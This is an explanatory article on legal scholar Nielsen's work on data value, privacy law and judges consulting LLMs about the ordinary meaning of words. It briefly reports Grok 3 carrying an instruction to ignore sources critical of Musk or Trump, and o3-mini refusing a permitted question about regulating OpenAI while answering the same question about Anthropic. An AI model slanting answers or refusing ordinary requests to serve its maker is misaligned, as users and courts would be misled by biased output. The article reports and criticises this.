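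Some of her evidence comes from public price lists. AmeriList, a company that sells mailing lists, charged $65 for a batch of affluent seniors and $85 for the same number of gun owners. Democratic donors cost $65 and Republican donors $70. (Nielsen takes the "M" in these prices to mean a million names. In the mailing-list trade it normally means a thousand, but the comparison works either way.)

In a study that Nielsen cites, Collis and colleagues found that participants wanted anything from under $250 to $10,000 or more for their Facebook data. Women, Black people and people on low incomes tended to ask for less. Nielsen concludes that giving people property rights in their data would not spread the profits equally.

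Prices reflect bargaining power and guesswork, so she also considered how much data improve a model. The standard measure is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It is the average improvement that a contributor's data make, taken over all the combinations of other data they could join. Suppose, with invented figures, that two clinics supply data for predicting a disease:

| Data used | Correct predictions |
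|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Clinic A | 70% |
| Clinic B | 52% |
| Both | 66% |

Clinic A adds 20 points if its data come first and 14 if they come after B's, so its Shapley value is 17. Clinic B adds 2 points if its data come first but subtracts 4 if they come second, so its value is −1. The two values sum to 16, the total improvement from using both clinics, which is one reason researchers consider the measure a fair way to divide credit. With many contributors there are too many combinations to calculate, so researchers estimate the values.

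Real data can have negative value too. The computer scientists Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou found that records from Nottingham made a model worse at predicting colon cancer across the United Kingdom. Nationally, age was the strongest predictor, but in Nottingham the patients with and without cancer were similar in age. Extra data may also add very little. In a study of Chicago taxis, each of the fifteen largest companies had enough records to predict demand across the city with over 96% accuracy, and using every company's records did little better.

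Nielsen used contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best model from the same data, to show differences in skill. In one contest with $100,000 in prizes, nearly 1,000 teams tried to detect contact between American football players on video. The most common score was about 0.7 out of 1, and the best teams reached 0.8. In two other contests, the winner's score fell within the most common range, and she suggests that there the data were "doing all the work". But both contests involved forecasting financial markets, so the teams may have had similar scores because none of them could find much to predict.

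Nielsen's main proposal for privacy law would require companies to work out which data are useful for a task and keep only those. She also doubts that newcomers always need huge stores of data to compete with large firms. Researchers who request data from online platforms under European law could often ask for a small, informative sample, which would give the platforms less excuse to refuse on security grounds.

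Other proposals favour companies. Deciding what data to record, and in what form, takes skill, and Nielsen fears that firms will invest less in it if they must hand over everything they hold about a customer on request. She suggests that regulators define which categories of data people can export, and in which formats. She cites one study that found 73% compliance with requests to delete data under the GDPR, and another that found only 29% compliance with requests to export data. She suggests that firms may be protecting valuable formats, but exporting a record may also be more work than deleting it.

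Nielsen's case for collecting less data has a practical problem, because a company usually has to collect some data before it can calculate their value. That value also applies to only one task, and records that are useless for one model may be essential to another. Nielsen insists that nobody's right to privacy should depend on the value of their data, but discarding unhelpful records can hurt people in other ways. A cancer model trained without Nottingham's patients may be more accurate for the country as a whole but less accurate for those patients, a kind of harm that *Practical Fairness* teaches engineers to look for.

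## Harvard and the articles of 2025 and 2026

Nielsen had moved to Harvard Law School by March 2024. The school's *2024-2025 Visiting Faculty Appointments* lists her as a visiting assistant professor, a fixed-term teaching and research post that legal scholars often hold before a permanent one. In 2024–2025 she taught privacy law, torts and The Economics of Information with Legal Applications, and ran a writing group on AI and law. According to the school's *2025-2026 Visiting Faculty Appointments*, she taught torts again in autumn 2025, then privacy law, another writing group and a new course, Law and Human Attention, in spring 2026. No reliable source gives her position for 2026–2027.

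Both lists include the dates of her degrees, which her conference biographies leave out: a bachelor's from Princeton in 2005, a master's from the University of Chicago in 2008, a law degree from Yale in 2011 and a master's from Columbia in 2014. The later list contains a mistake, dating another professor's degrees to 1900, but the two lists match on Nielsen. She is also listed in both as a Ph.D. candidate at ETH Zurich, which suggests that she had not finished her doctorate by 2025. At Harvard she is also a Faculty Associate of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and its effects on society.

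Four of the articles on her Harvard faculty page are dated 2025, although one of them appeared in a journal's autumn 2024 issue. Her only known publication from 2026, written with her former group at ETH, repeats the malpractice experiment.

### Accuracy and fairness

In *Too Accurate A.I.*, published in the *Michigan State Law Review*, Nielsen argues that AI can do harm by being accurate. Most complaints about AI in law concern its mistakes, such as an invented citation or a risk score that misjudges a defendant. Nielsen expects accurate AI to cause "substantial particularized harms to individuals as well as widely dispersed costs to society", and thinks these could come soon. The summary in the Berkman Klein Center's *Too Accurate AI* (2025) adds that accurate AI might also be part of the solution.

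An accurate prediction seldom hurts anyone until somebody acts on it. If a model correctly predicts that a woman will develop a serious illness, an insurer could use the prediction to raise her premium, but a doctor could use it to treat her early. A critic might therefore prefer to regulate how the insurer uses the prediction rather than the model's accuracy.

*AI's Categorical Fairness*, in the *American Journal of Law and Equality*, returned to fairness, the subject of her second book. Fairness had become more contested since the book came out. Narayanan, who was not writing about her article, complained that it had become "ritualized" in the bias audits spreading through hiring, education and welfare.

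### Whether a machine can invade privacy

If a program reads someone's messages and no person ever sees them, it is unclear whether the program has invaded that person's privacy. The law professor Ryan Calo discussed this problem in his 2010 essay *Peeping HALs*. He noted that designers were giving machines eyes, expressive faces and the ability to talk, and that people tend to react to such machines as if they were social beings. If so, a machine might make people feel watched even when nobody is looking.

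Nielsen's *Can AI, as Such, Invade Your Privacy?*, in the *Indiana Law Journal*, reports an experiment on what she calls the "social element" of surveillance. The psychologists Schlund and Zitek (2021) had already found, in four studies published in *I'll be Watching You*, that people felt a greater invasion of privacy when AI monitored them than when human managers did. People may feel differently, though, about software unconnected with their job.

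Judges have faced the same problem in privacy tort cases, where people sue over, for example, an intrusion into their private affairs or the publication of private facts. In *Algorithms and the Privacy Torts*, Nielsen (2025) surveyed recent consumer cases and found that courts generally accept that an algorithm can commit the wrongful act, whether by intruding, disclosing or publishing. They are more sceptical when an algorithm receives the information. In her words, algorithms "can act but not see". Using an algorithm also does not in itself make conduct more or less offensive.

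The distinction could leave a gap when a company passes a customer's medical secret to an advertising system that no human reads. A court might find no publicity because nobody learned the secret, even though the system used it to choose what to show the customer. Nielsen treats these rulings as an early sign of how courts will handle AI in general. They are probably a better guide to other disputes about information than to accidents, where a court must also decide what caused a physical injury and whether someone took enough care.

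### Privacy as a problem of public health

American privacy law relies heavily on notice and consent. A company publishes a policy, the customer clicks to accept it, and the law treats what follows as the customer's choice. *Privacy as a Matter of Public Health* (Lev-Aretz and Nielsen, 2024) compares this with the way the tobacco, processed-food and opioid industries made their customers responsible for the harm their products caused. Yafit Lev-Aretz is a law professor at Baruch College in New York.

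Lev-Aretz and Nielsen find that the technology and tobacco industries have much in common. In both, companies knew far more about their products than their customers did, the harm came late and affected only some users, and the largest firms could afford to lobby against regulation. They do not claim that technology companies deliberately copied the tobacco industry, or that every digital product is addictive.

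Their most familiar proposals borrow tools from public health but treat privacy as a separate goal. A government could tax data collection, as it taxes cigarettes, and spend the money on people harmed by the collection. It could also set up a "Personal Data FDA", modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, to audit what companies do with data. Some lawmakers have already stopped relying on consent alone. A 2024 Maryland law forbids companies to sell sensitive data even if the customer agrees.

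Lev-Aretz and Nielsen make a bolder proposal to treat privacy as one of the conditions of good health, because losing it can cause anxiety, depression and other illness. The evidence for this is uneven. They cite research on victims of identity theft, who can suffer severe distress, but most data collection is not a crime. They also cite a study of migrants under electronic monitoring and a commentary on surveillance at work. None of this shows how much harm ordinary shoppers suffer when a website records their purchases.

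At the far end of their scale, they imagine treating privacy violations as an epidemic in their own right. They call this a thought experiment and say it would take years of field study to find out whether it is feasible.

Lev-Aretz and Nielsen argue that public health officials, who need personal data to trace disease, have reason to ally with defenders of privacy, because people give accurate information only to institutions they trust to protect it. They point to Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, who called in June 2024 for warning labels on social media. Murthy wanted platforms to collect less sensitive data from children but to share their data on health effects with independent scientists.

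The comparison could also help with a legal obstacle. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that people who sue over a breach of a privacy statute must show a concrete injury as well as the breach. Privacy harms are often small, delayed or hard to trace, so many victims struggle to prove one. A health regulator can protect a whole population without waiting for each victim to prove an injury.

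But the regulator still has to know how serious the problem is. Privacy harms are harder to count than deaths from lung cancer, and scholars do not agree on what privacy is. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen answer that public health has no settled definition either, and that the field manages well enough. That helps with definition but not measurement, so a government that wanted to tax data collection would have little basis for choosing a rate.

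Lev-Aretz and Nielsen wrote a second article, *Privacy Notice and the Blame Game*, which they listed as forthcoming in 2025. They cite it for the point that companies escape responsibility when the law expects consumers to navigate privacy policies.

### Judge Newsom and the trampoline

Nielsen's most detailed work on LLMs from this period began with two opinions by Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge. American judges often interpret a contract or statute by asking what its words ordinarily mean. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the parties disputed whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Newsom thought about it for hours and found the dictionaries unhelpful, so he asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard. ChatGPT's answer supported calling it landscaping, and Bard's was more equivocal. Newsom concluded that the installation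 "just might be landscaping" and suggested that judges consider consulting LLMs about ordinary meaning. The court resolved the case on another ground.

Nielsen wrote *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* with Elena Glassman, a Harvard computer scientist who studies how people work with AI, and Chelse Swoopes, who was a doctoral student there. The essay appeared on SSRN, a website for research papers, in 2025. The three argue that a chat window is a poor tool for a judge consulting AI. It shows one answer from one model, although the same model may answer differently the next time. It also gives the judge no easy way to compare many answers, vary the question or keep a dated record. Newsom printed his conversations in an appendix but gave little indication of when they took place.

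The date turned out to matter. Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the court published *Snell*. Newsom mentioned the change but did not report asking Gemini. In March 2025 the team put his trampoline question to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, ten times each, and sorted the answers:

| Is it landscaping? | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 | 0 |
| Leaning yes | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 |
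| Leaning no | 0 | 10 |
| No | 0 | 0 |

Nielsen and colleagues conclude that Newsom's result was brittle, both because models differ and because a single model's answers vary. The table supports only the first reason. GPT-4 always favored one side and Gemini always favored the other, so a judge who asked GPT-4 ten times would only have become more confident, and would have needed to ask a different model to see the disagreement. Newsom did ask a second model, but it was out of date by the time the court published his opinion.

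The team suggests that he may have left the test unrepeated because copying and pasting was too laborious. This is possible, but asking two questions again takes only a few minutes in any chat window. The team's own results are also dated, because it chose to report its earliest recorded tests, to stay as close as possible in time to Newsom's, and both models are now obsolete.

For these tests they used ChainForge, free software that began as an academic project. The user types a question once, then chooses the models and the number of answers. ChainForge can save the questions and answers in a dated file that others can check. It requires an access key from each AI company but no programming.

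### Thirty answers about restraint

Newsom took more samples in *United States v. Deleon*, later in 2024. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left, all in about a minute. The court had to decide whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier, which can lengthen a sentence under federal guidelines. Newsom agreed that precedent settled the case but wanted his court to reconsider that precedent. He asked three models ten times each what the phrase meant. The answers shared a "common core", which was that physical restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or some device.

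Someone who reads thirty answers, nearly 2,000 words in all, may notice mainly what they expect to find. Nielsen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Positional Diction Clustering, which matches sentences that have similar wording and come at similar points in their answers. One view shows matching sentences in the same colour, and a second fades repeated words so that differences stand out. All thirty answers contained a sentence about using force or restraints to limit movement, which supports Newsom's reading. The same core appeared when they increased the sample from 10 to 100.

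Some of those differences bear directly on the case. Of the answers printed in the essay, four of Claude's ten contrast physical restraint with verbal restraint, and one of Gemini's contrasts it with being told not to move. None of GPT-4's answers makes this distinction. A robber who keeps someone still with a gun and a command is close to the line between the two, so a judge might learn more from the few answers that mention the distinction than from what all the answers have in common.

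Nielsen and colleagues reject Newsom's assumption that agreement among answers makes them more likely to be correct. A model can repeat the same mistake, and Swoopes had previously found that consistent but wrong answers can make people doubt their own correct beliefs. A screen on which every answer turns green could have the same effect. Nielsen and colleagues demonstrate the software but do not test it on judges, so the essay does not establish whether this happens.

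Nielsen had relied on a single chatbot answer herself. In a footnote to the public health article, she and Lev-Aretz used a paragraph that ChatGPT wrote on 17 October 2024 to describe the privacy crisis, though they gave the prompt, the date and a link to the conversation.

### Asking AI when the case is hard

In the essay, Nielsen and colleagues also suspect that judges will ask LLMs for help when precedents and dictionaries have failed, at which point a judge has little left to check the answer against. In 1984 the law professor George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein argued that the disputes that reach judgment are selected in a similar way. When both sides can foresee the result, they usually settle, so courts see a disproportionate number of close cases.

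They have no direct evidence that judges behave like this, apart from Newsom's two cases, which he may have chosen to make a point. But they cite research in which child-protection workers relied more on an algorithm when they were unsure about a family. They also worry about anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. In one experiment they cite, an arbitrary number influenced sentencing at least as much as precedent did.

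For this reason they distrust other scholars' advice to ask a chatbot for the best arguments on both sides or to use its answer as a gut check in a close case. Either practice may influence an undecided judge.

Nielsen and colleagues are more hopeful about tools that leave the reading and writing to people. In Nielsen's experiment, highlighting had made law students faster but no less accurate. A tool called GP-TSM fades the less important words in a sentence but keeps them legible, and shows the text normally when the AI can't identify which words matter. CorpusStudio finds sentences in earlier documents that resemble the one the user is writing. Its designers built it for academic papers, but Nielsen and colleagues think a version for law could help a judge who rarely handles antitrust cases.

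### Whether judges should ask at all

A better interface would not resolve the objection in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that judges should not treat LLMs as a source of ordinary meaning at all, because the companies that make them shape what they produce.

Part of this happens without bad intent. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. At that stage, it might respond to "What is landscaping?" with only more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Developers then train the model further on examples of helpful answers, many written by a small group of people or by other models. This makes the model more useful but its writing less like ordinary speech. Curl and colleagues trace ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" to workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where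 the word is more common in formal English.

Companies can also change their models' answers on purpose. xAI's Grok 3 had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and the company blamed an employee for it. When Curl and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini for examples of legislation that could inspire a law aimed at companies like OpenAI, it refused, but it answered when they asked about Anthropic instead. A company with a case in court could, in principle, adjust how its model interprets a disputed word, and a judge would have trouble detecting the change.

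Judges already rely on clerks and dictionaries, which have biases of their own. Curl and colleagues reply that a clerk works for the judge, not for OpenAI. A judge who looks up "landscaping" in a dictionary still has to decide whether a trampoline qualifies. An LLM will answer that question directly, which makes it easier to defer to.

American judges are also divided over the use of AI. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a dissenting judge on the District of Columbia's highest court supported his position with answers from ChatGPT. The majority rejected ChatGPT as a guide to common knowledge, and a third judge was hopeful about AI in courts if courts could resolve concerns such as security and privacy.

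Nielsen and colleagues say they share these concerns, and they thank Justin Curl, the lead author of the opposing article, for research assistance. They call their own criticism "orthogonal", meaning that it applies however good or bad the model is. Their software answers part of the objection. If one company tampered with its model, comparing it with a rival's might reveal the difference, much as GPT-4 and Gemini gave different answers about the trampoline. But it cannot reveal a bias that all the models share, or show the judge which model is right.

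The two groups agree on much in practice. Curl and colleagues accept that LLMs can help judges find historical sources and perhaps draft documents, and Nielsen and colleagues see most promise in tools for reading and drafting. On ordinary meaning, Curl and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a judge using ChainForge can see much more of what the models produce but still has no evidence of how ordinary people use a word.
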